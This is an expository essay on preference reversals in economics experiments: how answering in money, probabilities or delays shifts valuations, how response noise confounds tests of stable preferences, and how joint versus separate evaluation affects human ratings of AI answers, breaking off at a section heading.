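Some of the gaps in money were too small to rule out chance, including those for all three pairings with the 23% bet. The gaps in probability and delay were much clearer and ranked the options in the same order as people's choices.

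This doesn't make the probability answers accurate. A person who cared only about average winnings would value all six bets as equal to an 18% to 19% chance of $24, yet the medians for likely bets and long shots were about 30 percentage points apart. Risk aversion could explain some of that gap. But answering in probabilities could also produce the gap by inflating the value people gave to likely bets. The valuations would then agree with the choices because the bias happened to favor the option people chose anyway.

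### Why the units matter

Shubatt and Yang explain both orders by how easily people can compare an option with the possible answers. In their model, the ease of comparing options x and y is

$$\tau_{xy} = H\left(\frac{|v_x - v_y|}{d(x,y)}\right)$$

where v is the value of each option, d measures how different their features are, and H is an increasing function. Comparisons are easy when one option is much better, or when the options differ so little in their features that there isn't much to trade off. If one option is at least as good in every respect and better in some, the ratio reaches its maximum of 1.

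For gambles, we can find d by lining up the outcomes of each option from best to worst and averaging the gaps. Compared with a sure $4, a 94% chance of $4.75 pays $0.75 more in 94% of cases and $4 less in the other 6%, so d is about $0.95. The bet's average payoff is about $0.47 above $4, and dividing that difference by d gives a ratio of 0.49. A 19% chance of $23.50 has the same average payoff, but it pays $19.50 more than $4 when it wins and $4 less when it loses, so d is about $6.95 and the ratio is only 0.07.

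We can repeat the calculation with a 1 in 6 chance of $24 in place of the sure $4, since both are worth $4 on average:

| Bet | Compared with a sure $4 | Compared with a 1 in 6 chance of $24 |
|---|---|---|
| 94% chance of $4.75 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 19% chance of $23.50 | 0.07 | 0.74 |

These ratios treat every dollar as equally valuable. Changing the units makes the long shot easy to compare and the likely bet hard.

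When a comparison is hard, the model predicts that people's answers will drift towards the middle of the range of plausible answers. Plausible prices for the long shot run from nothing to $23.50. The middle is $11.75, well above the bet's average payoff of $4.47, so the drift raises its price. For the likely bet the middle is about $2.38, so the drift lowers its price. If people instead state what chance of winning $24 would be as good as the bet, plausible answers for the likely bet run up to 94%. The middle is then 47%, and the likely bet is the one overvalued. Direct choices are noisy in this model but don't have the same bias, because people aren't placing an option on a scale.

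Participants also reported how uncertain they were about their valuations. When they answered in money, their average uncertainty was 56% higher for long shots than for likely bets, and when they answered in probabilities, it was 16% lower. For delayed payments, uncertainty was 32% lower for later payments than for sooner ones when people answered in delays, and 10% higher when they answered in money, though the 10% difference could easily be chance. Among participants who valued options in money, those with above-average uncertainty reversed their preferences about 16 percentage points more often in both experiments, though the result for gambles fell just short of statistical significance. This comparison is between people, so it may partly reflect inattentive participants who were both unsure and inconsistent.

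Another experiment, with 302 participants, covered a wider range of probabilities and delays. When people gave certainty equivalents, they showed the fourfold pattern's usual taste for unlikely gains and caution about likely ones. When they gave probability equivalents, they looked more cautious at low probabilities and less cautious at high ones than their certainty equivalents had implied. When people valued delayed payments in money, they seemed impatient about short delays and patient about long ones. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and often treat it as a basic feature of how people think about the future. Asking for time equivalents reversed the pattern. Hyperbolic discounting was also stronger in the money valuations than in choices between payments, which suggests that the valuation task produces some of it.

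### What happened when people priced bets in probabilities

Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, reversed the usual selling task. They gave the participant cash and asked what minimum chance of winning a prize she would accept in exchange for it. The computer then drew a chance at random. If it was higher than the one she had named, she gave up the cash and played the gamble at the drawn chance. Otherwise, she kept the cash. Her best strategy was to answer truthfully, as with the random offers for selling a bet.

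Suppose she says that a 40% chance of $40 is as good as $10, and that a 75% chance of $12 is as good as $8. The experimenters later offer her a choice between the two gambles she created, after moving the probabilities by a percentage point or two to favor the one she equated with more cash. She should choose the $40 gamble, and choosing the $12 gamble counts as a standard reversal.

The 60 participants made these decisions for five pairs of gambles and also put money values on bets with the same prizes. The rate of standard reversals was 45% with money answers and 17% with probability answers. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the 17% includes a pair for which the design ruled out standard reversals. Across the four pairs that allowed them, the rate still fell by about half, from 43% to 21%.

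The fifth pair makes the result harder to interpret, because reversals there were about as common as with money answers but went in the opposite direction. The participant had received more cash for the $12 gamble than for the $40 one, so only a non-standard reversal was possible, and 52% of participants made one. With money answers, 53% had made a standard reversal on that pair and nobody had made a non-standard one. One possible reason is that people asked for too high a chance of $40 in return for a small amount of cash. That would make the $40 gamble more attractive when they saw it again, preventing some standard reversals and creating some non-standard ones.

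Probability answers were also no more coherent among themselves. When answering in probabilities, about 22% of participants implied that a 62% chance of $12 was worth more than a 93% chance of $12, compared with 10% when answering in money. On two questions with an obviously correct answer, such as what chance of $12 is as good as $12 in cash, 30% got both wrong by more than a percentage point with probabilities, compared with 17% with money. However, more people got both right with probabilities (50%, against 38%), so the evidence on careless mistakes is mixed.

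Collins and James attribute the remaining reversals to random variation in choice. On the four comparable pairs, their fitted model of that variation predicted reversal rates of 20% with money, less than half the observed rate, and 29% with probabilities, somewhat above the observed rate. They also used each kind of answer separately to estimate each participant's risk aversion. The estimates from money, probabilities and choices were essentially uncorrelated, so fewer reversals between probabilities and choices didn't mean that the two tasks measured the same attitude to risk.

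### Valuing health

Health economists often use one of two matching tasks to value states of health. In the standard gamble, a person compares living in poor health for certain with a treatment that brings either full health or death, and adjusts the chance of full health until the two options seem equally good. In the time trade-off, she compares a fixed number of years in poor health with fewer years in full health, and adjusts the number of years in full health until the two options seem equally good.

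Suppose someone considers ten years of poor health as good as seven healthy years. If each additional year matters equally to her, she should also consider those ten years as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of ten healthy years and a 30% chance of immediate death. But if later years matter less, so that her utility grows with the square root of the years, the chance of ten healthy years should be about 84%, because √0.7 is about 0.84. Asking for a number of years and asking for a probability can therefore produce different scores even when her preferences are consistent. To show a method effect, a researcher has to know how she values extra years, or compare rankings instead of scores.

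Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Wakker (1997), in *Preference Reversals*, compared how people rank periods of illness by direct choice and by time trade-off. They recruited women who would rather live 25 years with metastasized breast cancer than 50, presumably because they thought the later years would be worse than death. They specified that death at the end of either period would be painless and accidental. When asked in the time trade-off how many healthy years would be equally good, 23 of the 33 women nonetheless gave a higher number for the 50 years than for the 25. In a classroom version, 14 of 17 students did the same. Most participants showed a similar reversal when the illness was migraine on several days a week.

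This reversal is hard to explain by a change in how much weight people gave an attribute. The two options involved the same illness and differed only in duration, so giving duration more weight could strengthen a preference between them but shouldn't reverse it. The participants who reversed equated 50 years of illness with 27.2 healthy years on average, and 25 years with 13.9. Both answers are a little over half of the stated time, so these participants may have taken a fixed proportion of whatever number they saw. When the researchers pointed out the contradiction to seven of the women, only one changed her answers, and not by enough to remove it.

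*Reducing preference reversals* (Pinto-Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues, 2018) used a version of the standard gamble with 250 students in Spain. One treatment offered a high chance of living in poor health, the other offered a lower chance of living in better health, and patients died if either failed. Students chose between the treatments and also valued each one by the chance of full health they considered equally good. The valuation used a series of choices, and for 150 students it was easy to see that these were narrowing in on a value. By their third round of answers, these students produced 54 reversals in which they chose the treatment offering better health but put a higher value on the one more likely to succeed, and only 1 reversal in the opposite direction.

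For the other 100 students, the experimenters mixed the choices for different treatments together to make the purpose harder to see. The corresponding numbers were 15 and 6. Both groups' answers involved the same probabilities, so the units can't be the only cause of the imbalance. Pinto-Prades and colleagues suggest that people weigh attributes differently when they realize they are looking for the point where two options are equally good than when they think they are picking the better one.

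### Agreement on direction, disagreement on size

In the gambling and delayed-payment studies, people favor long shots and later, larger payments more when they answer with an amount of money than when they choose between options. Answering with a probability or a delay instead shifts their preferences towards likely bets and sooner payments. The studies differ on whether this shift makes the answers match people's choices or goes too far.

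Pinto-Prades and colleagues recount that Slovic, Griffin and Tversky found no reversals when people stated the chance of winning that would make a long shot as good as a given likely bet. When Butler and Loomes had people value both bets as chances of a larger prize, the imbalance between standard and non-standard reversals changed direction. Collins and James report that in Butler and Loomes's data, standard reversals made up 50% of decisions with money answers and non-standard ones 1%, while with probability answers the figures were 5% and 18%. When Collins and James ran a similar task with more pairs of bets, the two kinds of reversal were equally common, at about 16% each. The three studies got different results with probability answers, so the outcome must also depend on the particular gambles and on what the person is comparing them with.

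An attribute doesn't always count for more when people answer in its units. In an experiment by Fischer and Hawkins, people considered apartments that differed in price and in distance from a university campus. Scale compatibility predicts that price should count for more when people fill in a missing price than when they choose directly. But only 31% favored the cheaper apartment when filling in a price, compared with 55% in a direct choice. Apparently, price was the more important attribute and the prominence effect outweighed scale compatibility.

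Findings also conflict on whether probability equivalents make people look more cautious in general. Scale compatibility suggests they should, because stating a probability draws attention to the certainty of the sure sum. Another explanation is that people who start with a sure sum treat the chance of ending up with nothing as a loss and ask for better odds to compensate. Both explanations fit the higher utilities that Hershey and Schoemaker found, but neither explains why probability equivalents made people look less cautious at high probabilities in Shubatt and Yang's experiment. If that pattern holds generally, studies of unlikely and likely gains will find opposite biases, so no single correction will convert probability equivalents into certainty equivalents.

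## How to tell a changed preference from a noisy answer

People give inconsistent answers even when the question stays the same. In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee offered people a bet with a 1 in 3 chance of losing 5 cents and a 2 in 3 chance of winning a prize. They varied the prize and repeated each version up to 14 times over several weeks. One participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, his acceptance rate rose from 7% to 93%. Many later studies of repeated choices found the same kind of variation (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017, *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*).

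Because of response noise, two methods will disagree to some extent even if nobody's preference depends on the method. To show that the method changed people's preferences, a researcher first has to work out how much disagreement could come from noise alone.

### Comparing two percentages

Experimenters usually compare the share of people who choose the safer option with the share who assign it a higher value. Under this test, stable preferences should make the two shares equal.

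Comparing the two kinds of reversal is another form of the same test. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* sorts answers about a likely bet and a long shot into four groups. Some people favor the likely bet both times, and some favor the long shot both times. In a standard reversal, people choose the likely bet but value the long shot higher, and in a non-standard reversal they do the opposite. The share choosing the likely bet is the first group plus the standard reversals, and the share valuing it higher is the first group plus the non-standard reversals. The difference between the shares is therefore the standard reversals minus the non-standard ones. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's version with imaginary payoffs and selling prices, this was 42.5% minus 3.1%, so the share choosing the likely bet was about 39 percentage points larger than the share valuing it higher.

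The trouble is that the two shares should be equal only if choices and valuations are equally noisy. Suppose a bet is worth exactly $15 to someone, and we offer her $13 instead. When she chooses, she acts as if the bet were worth $15 plus a random error with a standard deviation of $4. When she states a value, the error has a standard deviation of only $2. Both errors are normally distributed and average zero. She favors the sure sum whenever her noisy value for the bet falls below $13, so

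$$P_{\text{choice}} = \Phi\left(\frac{13-15}{4}\right) \approx 0.31 \qquad P_{\text{valuation}} = \Phi\left(\frac{13-15}{2}\right) \approx 0.16$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If we asked many people like her, 31% would choose the safe option and 16% would value it higher. The usual test would detect a change of preference, given enough people, although the bet is worth $15 to all of them in both tasks.

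The direction of the error depends on the sum we offer:

| Sure sum | Favor it when choosing | Favor it when valuing |
|---|---|---|
| $13 | 31% | 16% |
| $15 | 50% | 50% |
| $17 | 69% | 84% |

A researcher who offered only $13 would conclude that people are more cautious when they choose, and one who offered only $17 would conclude the opposite. If the bet's true value varies from person to person, the gap is smaller but doesn't disappear. With a standard deviation of $3, the shares at $13 are 34% and 29%.

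O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. They make the fairly ordinary assumptions that one kind of answer is noisier than the other, that errors are symmetric and unrelated to preferences, and that preferences follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak. The two shares then match only if the sum on offer happens to equal the average certainty equivalent, which an experimenter rarely knows in advance.

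### What stable preferences allow

If stable preferences don't predict equality, we need to know which results they rule out. O'Donoghue and colleagues model a person whose choices and valuations are both based on a single certainty equivalent, plus an error that averages zero in each task.

Even if someone's errors average zero, the percentage of her valuations that favor a bet and the percentage of her choices that favor it can take any combination of values. Suppose a bet is worth $12 to her, and we offer her $13 instead. If she overstates the bet's value by $2 four times in five and understates it by $8 the fifth time, her errors average zero, yet 80% of her valuations are above $13. Her choices between the bet and the $13 could be much more evenly split.

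O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore assume that errors are symmetric, so an error of +$3 is as likely as one of −$3. In both tasks, someone who prefers the sure sum will then favor it at least half the time, and someone who prefers the bet will favor the sum at most half the time. The percentage of the time a person favors the sum can differ between the tasks, but it can't be above 50% in one and below 50% in the other.

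A group of such people can show what looks like a large reversal between choices and valuations, even though nobody's preference depends on the task. In a hypothetical group, half the people prefer the sure sum. They choose it 95% of the time, but their valuations are noisy and favor it only 55% of the time. The other half prefer the bet, but their choices are noisy, so they choose the sure sum 45% of the time, while only 5% of their valuations favor it. Overall, the sure sum wins 70% of choices and 30% of valuations.

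If we assume only that noise is symmetric, the two shares can differ by up to 50 points, so even the 39-point gap from 1971 is compatible with stable preferences. If noise is also unrelated to what people prefer, the 70% and 30% in the example become impossible, but most other results remain possible. The strictest version adds that preferences are symmetric around their average, so the group must be on the same side of 50% in both tasks, just as an individual must. If we plot one share against the other, the three sets of assumptions allow 75%, 67% and 50% of the square of possible results.

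O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to two sets of data. The first contains 323 earlier experiments, most of them from Lu's meta-analysis of preference reversals. Nine compare a single choice with the same choice placed in a price list, where people choose between a fixed option and a series of rising amounts. The second set contains 424 experiments from *Distinguishing common ratio preferences from common ratio effects using paired valuation tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) and a follow-up study. In these experiments, the same people made choices and gave valuations, though McGranaghan and colleagues were studying something else.

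The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones, which is the familiar pattern. The table gives the percentage of experiments in which each test rejected stable preferences:

| What the test assumes | Earlier experiments | McGranaghan data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal noise in both tasks (the usual test) | 56% | 56% |
| Symmetric preferences, and symmetric noise unrelated to them | 20% | 12% |
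| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Symmetric noise | 3% | 0% |

The figures in the first row count only experiments in which the safer option did significantly better in choices. The other figures also allow for sampling error. For example, 45% of the earlier experiments had shares on opposite sides of 50%, but in most of these at least one share was too close to 50% to be sure which side the true share was on.

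These results show that a difference between two percentages, which is all that many of the older experiments reported, usually isn't enough to tell a changed preference from a noisy answer. They don't show that preferences are stable in 80% or 90% of experiments, because the tests miss many real changes. If a method reduced support for the safer option from 90% to 60%, for example, both shares would still be above 50%, and even the strictest of the three new tests would not detect the change.

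### Linking each choice to the same person's valuation

A researcher can learn much more when the same people do both tasks and she has their exact valuations. Their average valuation estimates the average preference. Under the strictest assumptions above, most people should choose the sure sum when it is higher than that average and refuse it when it is lower.

In the McGranaghan data, people chose the safer option 64.5% of the time when the amount on offer was above the average valuation and 36.4% of the time when it was below. O'Donoghue and colleagues also divided the answers into 40 groups by how far the amount was from the average, and 38 of them fit the prediction. So in aggregate, choices follow valuations quite closely.

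The next step is to compare each choice with that person's own stated valuation, allowing for error in both. In the earlier example, the average value of the bet is $15, and the standard deviations are $3 between people, $4 for errors in choices and $2 for errors in valuations. People who say the bet is worth $19 are more likely to have overstated its value than understated it, and it is worth about $17.80 to them on average. If offered $19 instead of the bet, they should therefore take the money about 61% of the time, rather than the 50% we would expect if valuations had no error. People who state $11 should choose $11 over the bet only 39% of the time.

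O'Donoghue and colleagues found 3,280 answers in which the amount on offer was within $1 of the person's own valuation. When that amount was above average, people chose the safer option 63% of the time, as predicted. When it was below average, they were predicted to choose it less than half the time but chose it 55% of the time. Their preferences may have changed. But the prediction assumes that valuations are symmetric, and these were not (the median was $2.77 above the average), so the prediction may have failed for that reason instead.

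The most powerful test assumes that preferences and errors all follow normal distributions. The probability that person i chooses the sure sum y is then

$$P_i = \Phi\left(\alpha + \beta_1\,(y - \bar{v}) + \beta_2\,(y - v_i)\right)$$

where v̄ is the average valuation and vᵢ is her own. If she states exactly the average valuation and we offer her that sum, both brackets are zero. With stable preferences she should choose the sum half the time, which means α should be zero. If the bet were worth $2 less to people when they choose than when they value it, and the other numbers stayed as in the example, she would choose the sum 68% of the time. To estimate α, a researcher needs several different sums for the same bet, because a single sum can't separate the effect of α from that of β₁.

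The McGranaghan data contain 84 suitable groupings, each with one valuation task and four or six amounts. On average, about 815 people completed each task. O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable average preferences in 65 of the groupings using the formula above, and in 69 using a second method that estimates the average preference along with the other unknowns. Both rejection rates are roughly 80%, whereas the coarser tests rejected stability at most 12% of the time in the same data.

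But the changes didn't all go the same way. People were more cautious when choosing in 54% of groupings by one method and 48% by the other. The direction depended on what they were comparing:

| Comparison | Groupings | More cautious when | Choices of the safer option where 50% would mean no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum and a bet with two outcomes | 14 | Choosing | 62% to 63% |
| Sure sum and a bet with three outcomes | 20 | Valuing | 37% to 42% |
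| Two bets with two outcomes each | 50 | Neither | 50% to 54% |

The same analysis suggests why earlier researchers saw a single direction. Choices were about twice as variable as valuations. If preferences vary equally in the two tasks, the extra variation must be noise, which pulls the share choosing the safer option towards 50%. In about 70% of the answers, the amount on offer was below the average valuation, so noise would raise that share. This is the $13 case from the worked example, and it probably explains some of the apparent caution in people's choices.

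The results depend on the assumption of normal distributions, and O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection could instead mean this assumption is wrong. Some of the 80% may therefore reflect skewed answers.

### Repeating the questions

Loomes and Pogrebna relied less on assumptions about noise and more on repetition. In their second experiment, 184 people in Warwick chose eight times between a long shot (a 25% chance of £50) and a likely bet (an 80% chance of £12). They also chose between each bet and a range of sure sums, four times for each sum. Loomes and Pogrebna used these choices to work out the sure sum at which a person would pick the bet about half the time. Finally, each person stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider that started at zero. The instructions avoided mentioning buying, selling or prices.

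The experimenters then checked whether the bet each person chose most often was also the one she valued more. They found 12 standard reversals and 1 non-standard one when they inferred the values from choices, and 117 standard and 1 non-standard when they used the median of each person's stated values.

Noise can't easily explain the answers of these 117 people. Of them, 102 chose the likely bet all eight times, and 85 of those 102 also valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the likely bet could pay. Across the whole group, people chose the likely bet 80% of the time, but only 14% of them gave it the higher stated value. This gap of 66 percentage points is larger than the 50 that even the loosest version of the symmetric-noise model allows.

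The 12 reversals are less clear. The imbalance of 12 to 1 is unlikely to be chance, but Loomes and Pogrebna show that noise can produce such an imbalance by itself. Take 100 people who are equally likely to choose either bet, and who would pick each bet half the time against the same sure sum. Now offer them a somewhat larger sum. Choices about the long shot are more variable, so they still prefer it to the sum 27% of the time, compared with 7% for the likely bet. The chance that someone prefers the long shot to the sum, the sum to the likely bet, and the likely bet to the long shot is

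$$0.27 \times 0.93 \times 0.5 \approx 0.126$$

The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 0.026. We would expect 12 or 13 people to make the first cycle and 2 or 3 the second, a difference that could be statistically significant on a standard test. Tversky and colleagues attributed a tenth of the reversals in their 1990 data to intransitive choices. They asked each question about the sure sum once, so some of those reversals could have been noise of this kind.

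Loomes and Pogrebna found a strong one-way effect, while the McGranaghan data show no overall direction. The valuation methods probably explain much of the difference. McGranaghan and colleagues used price lists, which derive a valuation from a series of choices. Loomes and Pogrebna's inferred values also came from choices, and those values produced few reversals. Most of the reversals in their data appeared only when people had to produce a figure. The bets differed too, and a 25% chance of £50 gives people plenty of room to overstate its value.

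### Noise that pushes answers in one direction

Everything so far assumes that errors are as likely to raise a valuation as to lower it. MacCrimmon and Smith questioned this in 1986. Nobody would sensibly value an 80% chance of £12 at more than £12, but someone could value a 25% chance of £50 at anything up to £50 without being obviously wrong. Someone who isn't sure what the bets are worth therefore has more room to err upwards on the long shot. The Warwick data fit this idea in one respect, because the standard deviation of a person's four stated values averaged £4.32 for the long shot and £0.88 for the likely bet. Stated values for the long shot also averaged £18.32, much higher than the £6.55 average inferred from choices. For the likely bet, the averages were £8.87 stated and £8.18 inferred.

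*Cognitive frictions and canonical patterns in risk-taking* (Bouchouicha, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation of why people answer differently when choices appear one at a time than when they appear in a list. As O'Donoghue and colleagues describe it, people have stable preferences but register values imprecisely, and the same imprecision biases their answers by different amounts because each procedure makes different demands on them. Bouchouicha and colleagues report experimental results that fit this explanation. Shubatt and Yang explain differences between valuation tasks in a similar way.

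Noise also depends on effort. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2025) found in a large experimental dataset that noise varied with the costs and benefits of paying attention. For a more complex but commonly used task, the paper estimates that ignoring errors caused by inattention biases the median person's measured risk aversion by 50%. If researchers compared results from such a task with those from a simpler one, they could find a large difference in risk aversion even when people had the same preferences and differed only in how hard they tried.

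If any of these accounts is right, rejecting the hypothesis of stable preferences with a test that assumes symmetric noise doesn't show that preferences changed. The test treats any average difference between the tasks as a difference in preference, even when the preference is stable and one method measures it with a bias.

### What noise does to paired valuations

A dispute about the Allais paradox shows how much can depend on the model of noise. McGranaghan and colleagues studied a form of the paradox called the common ratio effect. Suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both chances by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Under expected utility theory, her preference should stay the same, because both expected utilities are a quarter of what they were. Yet in an early experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, 80% of people chose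 the sure option in the first kind of problem, while 65% chose the larger prize in the second.

Noise can produce a milder version of this pattern. Suppose the sure $30 has 1 unit more expected utility than the alternative, and the errors people make in comparing options have a standard deviation of 1 unit. People would then choose the $30 about 84% of the time. In the second problem, the $30 prize has an advantage of only 0.25 units but the errors stay the same size, so people would choose it about 60% of the time. An experimenter who expected the same percentage in both problems would conclude that people had violated expected utility theory.

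McGranaghan and colleagues therefore used paired valuations. They would ask people what sure sum is as good as an 80% chance of $40, and then what prize would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $40. Someone who maximizes expected utility should give the same amount both times. In aggregate, they found no systematic common ratio effect, although individuals differed widely. People whose valuations showed the effect were also more likely to show it in their choices.

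Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) prove in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that noise can distort paired valuations too. This happens when errors are symmetric in utility but people answer in money. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount, so that an 80% chance of $40 is worth $25.60 to her. Her errors are equally likely to add or subtract 0.3 units of utility. Her two possible answers to the first question are about $28.70 and $22.70, which average $25.70. In the second question, she has only a 25% chance of the prize, so the prize's utility must change four times as much to offset the same error. Her possible answers are about $39.20 and $14.90, which average $27. The higher average looks like a small common ratio effect, although she maximizes expected utility apart from her errors.

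The distortion grows with her aversion to risk. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that when the chance in the first question is above one half, some degree of risk aversion and some form of symmetric noise can produce any pair of positive average valuations. This "anything goes" result is a worst case, because it includes averages above the $40 prize, which people could reach only by giving absurd answers. It doesn't show how large the bias was in the McGranaghan data. But it means we can't interpret a difference between average valuations, or the absence of one, without some idea of how the noise works.

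McGranaghan and colleagues also used a test that ignores averages and counts how often each of the two valuations is higher. Expected utility theory predicts a 50–50 split, but this prediction can fail if the errors in the two valuations are related. Suppose the errors in a person's first and second valuations are equally likely to be −1 and 0, 0 and +1, or +1 and −1. Each valuation's errors are symmetric on their own, yet the second valuation is higher two times out of three. The count is reliable if the errors are jointly symmetric, which is a stronger condition. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that a version of the problem also arises when the errors are independent.

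They recommend returning to choices and checking only whether the majority stays the same. Expected utility theory fails this test if most people choose the sure option in the first problem and most choose the larger prize in the second. O'Donoghue and colleagues apply the same rule about opposite sides of 50% to choices and valuations, and it is unbiased under a wide range of noise models. The theory failed in the direction of the common ratio effect in 41% of 143 earlier experiments, and in the opposite direction in 7%. In the McGranaghan data, both figures were 10%.

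The lower rate may reflect the choice of problems as much as the people. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what prospect theory, which allows for the common ratio effect, predicts for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The theory predicted the effect for only 383 of them, and in all 383 the sure sum was within 20% of the bet's average payoff. Researchers looking for the effect have mostly chosen problems close to that range, but McGranaghan and colleagues chose from a wider one.

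Echenique and Tserenjigmid also simulated choices by people who followed prospect theory and so didn't maximize expected utility. The majority test detected the violation in 9,727 of 10,000 simulations. A looser test that allowed any two shares within 50 points of each other detected it in 3. The looser test is the counterpart of the weakest one that O'Donoghue and colleagues used, which rejected stable preferences in almost none of their experiments. That low rejection rate is therefore very weak evidence that preferences are stable.

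### Whether there is one preference to find

The noise models assume that a person already has a value for an option before anyone asks about it. In Slovic's view, she may have no such value for an unfamiliar option and may construct one to answer each question. In the models' terms, she would then have one certainty equivalent when choosing and another when valuing, and neither would be a noisy measurement of the other.

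O'Donoghue and colleagues found an average difference in most groupings, as Slovic would expect. But we would also see this difference if people had one preference and a method measured it with a bias, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The pattern in repeated answers is more informative. The Warwick participants also stated values for a second long shot, and those who valued one highly almost always valued the other highly too. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean that both valuations put people in the same order. But the correlation between people's stated values for a long shot and the values inferred from their choices about the same bet was only 0.17. For likely bets, the two correlations were 0.85 and 0.31. If people make up their valuations on the spot, they evidently do so in much the same way each time, and that method has little to do with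 how they choose.

This favors Slovic over an account in which each person has a single value and a method inflates everyone's value by a similar amount, because that kind of bias would leave people in roughly the same order. It doesn't rule out a bias that varies between people. They could have stable preferences but differ greatly in how much they overstate the value of a long shot, with each person overstating it by a similar amount every time.

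Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which method reveals the true preference. They use choices as a reference point because most formal theories start from them. They argue that when both kinds of answer vary at random, it is harder to treat one as the standard and the other as biased.

The practical difference is whether a correction estimated on some options also works on others. The 84 groupings suggest that this would be hard to achieve. People were more cautious when choosing than when valuing if the bet had two outcomes, but the reverse was true if it had three, so a correction estimated on one kind of bet would make the answers about the other worse.

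### Designing a test

To tell a changed preference from noise, an experimenter should have the same people make choices and give valuations, and keep each person's exact answers. With separate groups, she can compare only overall shares and averages, and noise could explain a wide range of differences in the shares. She also needs several sums to compare with each bet, some below the average valuation and some above. She can estimate that average with a small pilot study.

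A researcher should repeat some questions in exactly the same form. This gives her a direct estimate of how often people contradict themselves when nothing has changed, so she doesn't have to infer the noise in each task from a model. She should space the repeats far apart, with other questions in between, because people who remember their first answer may give it again.

Repeating each choice makes an experiment long. Loomes and Pogrebna calculated that ten repeats of each choice, with sure sums £0.50 or £1 apart, could require 400 or 500 choices for a single pair of bets, so they used four repeats and limited the total to 200 to 300 questions. Four repeats are too few to trace how one person's choices vary with the sure sum, but they were enough to estimate roughly the sum at which that person was indifferent between taking it and taking the bet.

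Using both price lists and stated figures would show whether an effect comes from valuing an option or from having to name a number. The McGranaghan data included only price lists. In the Warwick experiment, Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values from separate choices and also asked for them directly, so they could trace most of the reversals to the stated figures.

The experimenter should choose a noise model before she sees the results, and then check whether the answers fit it. If valuations are skewed, medians are safer than averages. For an individual, the rule that both percentages must be on the same side of 50% requires only that the errors in the two tasks have the same median. The errors don't have to be symmetric.

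Finally, the researcher should include different kinds of options and set some of them aside. She can estimate the difference between methods on the remaining options and use it to predict answers about the ones she set aside. If the prediction works, she has found a bias she can correct, at least for options like these. If it fails even after allowing for noise, she has no good reason to describe one method as a distorted version of the other.

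## Scoring one AI answer against comparing two

When developers switch from ratings to pairwise comparisons, the rater names a winner instead of giving a number, and she sees two AI answers instead of one. Either difference could cause a change in the results. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, call the form of the judgment the evaluation scale and the number of options in view the evaluation mode, a distinction they credit to Goldstein and Einhorn.

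In a 1992 experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, participants judged two ways of dividing money with a neighbour. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people compared the two, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated each settlement by itself, 71% rated the equal one higher. As with AI answers, both the scale and the mode changed, so we can't tell from this result which mattered.

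### Changing only the number of options in view

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the form of the answer the same. He asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine that they owned a consulting firm and wanted to hire a programmer who could use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the last two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one, but all of them answered by stating the salary they would pay. Hsee and colleagues give the average salaries:

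| | 70 programs, grades 3.0 | 10 programs, grades 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, while students who saw only one candidate offered more if it was the one with better grades. The $2,000 gap in the first row could be chance by itself, but the change between the rows was much too large to be chance. Scale compatibility can't explain the change, since everyone answered in dollars.

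Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a 4.9 meant at their own university, but few could have said whether 10 KY programs was a lot. He asked the students who saw one candidate to rate how good an idea they had of each value, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. Someone who sees only one candidate therefore relies mostly on grades. If she sees 10 programs next to 70, she learns that 10 is not many and gives experience more weight.

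If this is right, telling people what counts as a good value should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD changers. One had less distortion (0.003%, against 0.01%) but held only 5 discs, while the other held 20. Students offered more for the changer with better sound when they saw both, but more for the 20-disc changer when they saw only one. Hsee told other students that distortion ranged from 0.002% to 0.012% in most models on the market, and they offered more for the better sound whether they saw one changer or both. Learning the range presumably didn't make sound quality more important to them, so the prominence effect is a poor explanation for the reversal.

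Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The order reversed when people saw both sets. An AI answer that makes 24 correct points might similarly get a better rating than a longer one that adds seven correct points and a few mistakes, but lose when raters compare the two. A rater who sees only one answer can mark it down for any mistakes they spot, but will find it hard to notice that it could have included seven more useful points.

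### The disagreement Bansal and colleagues found

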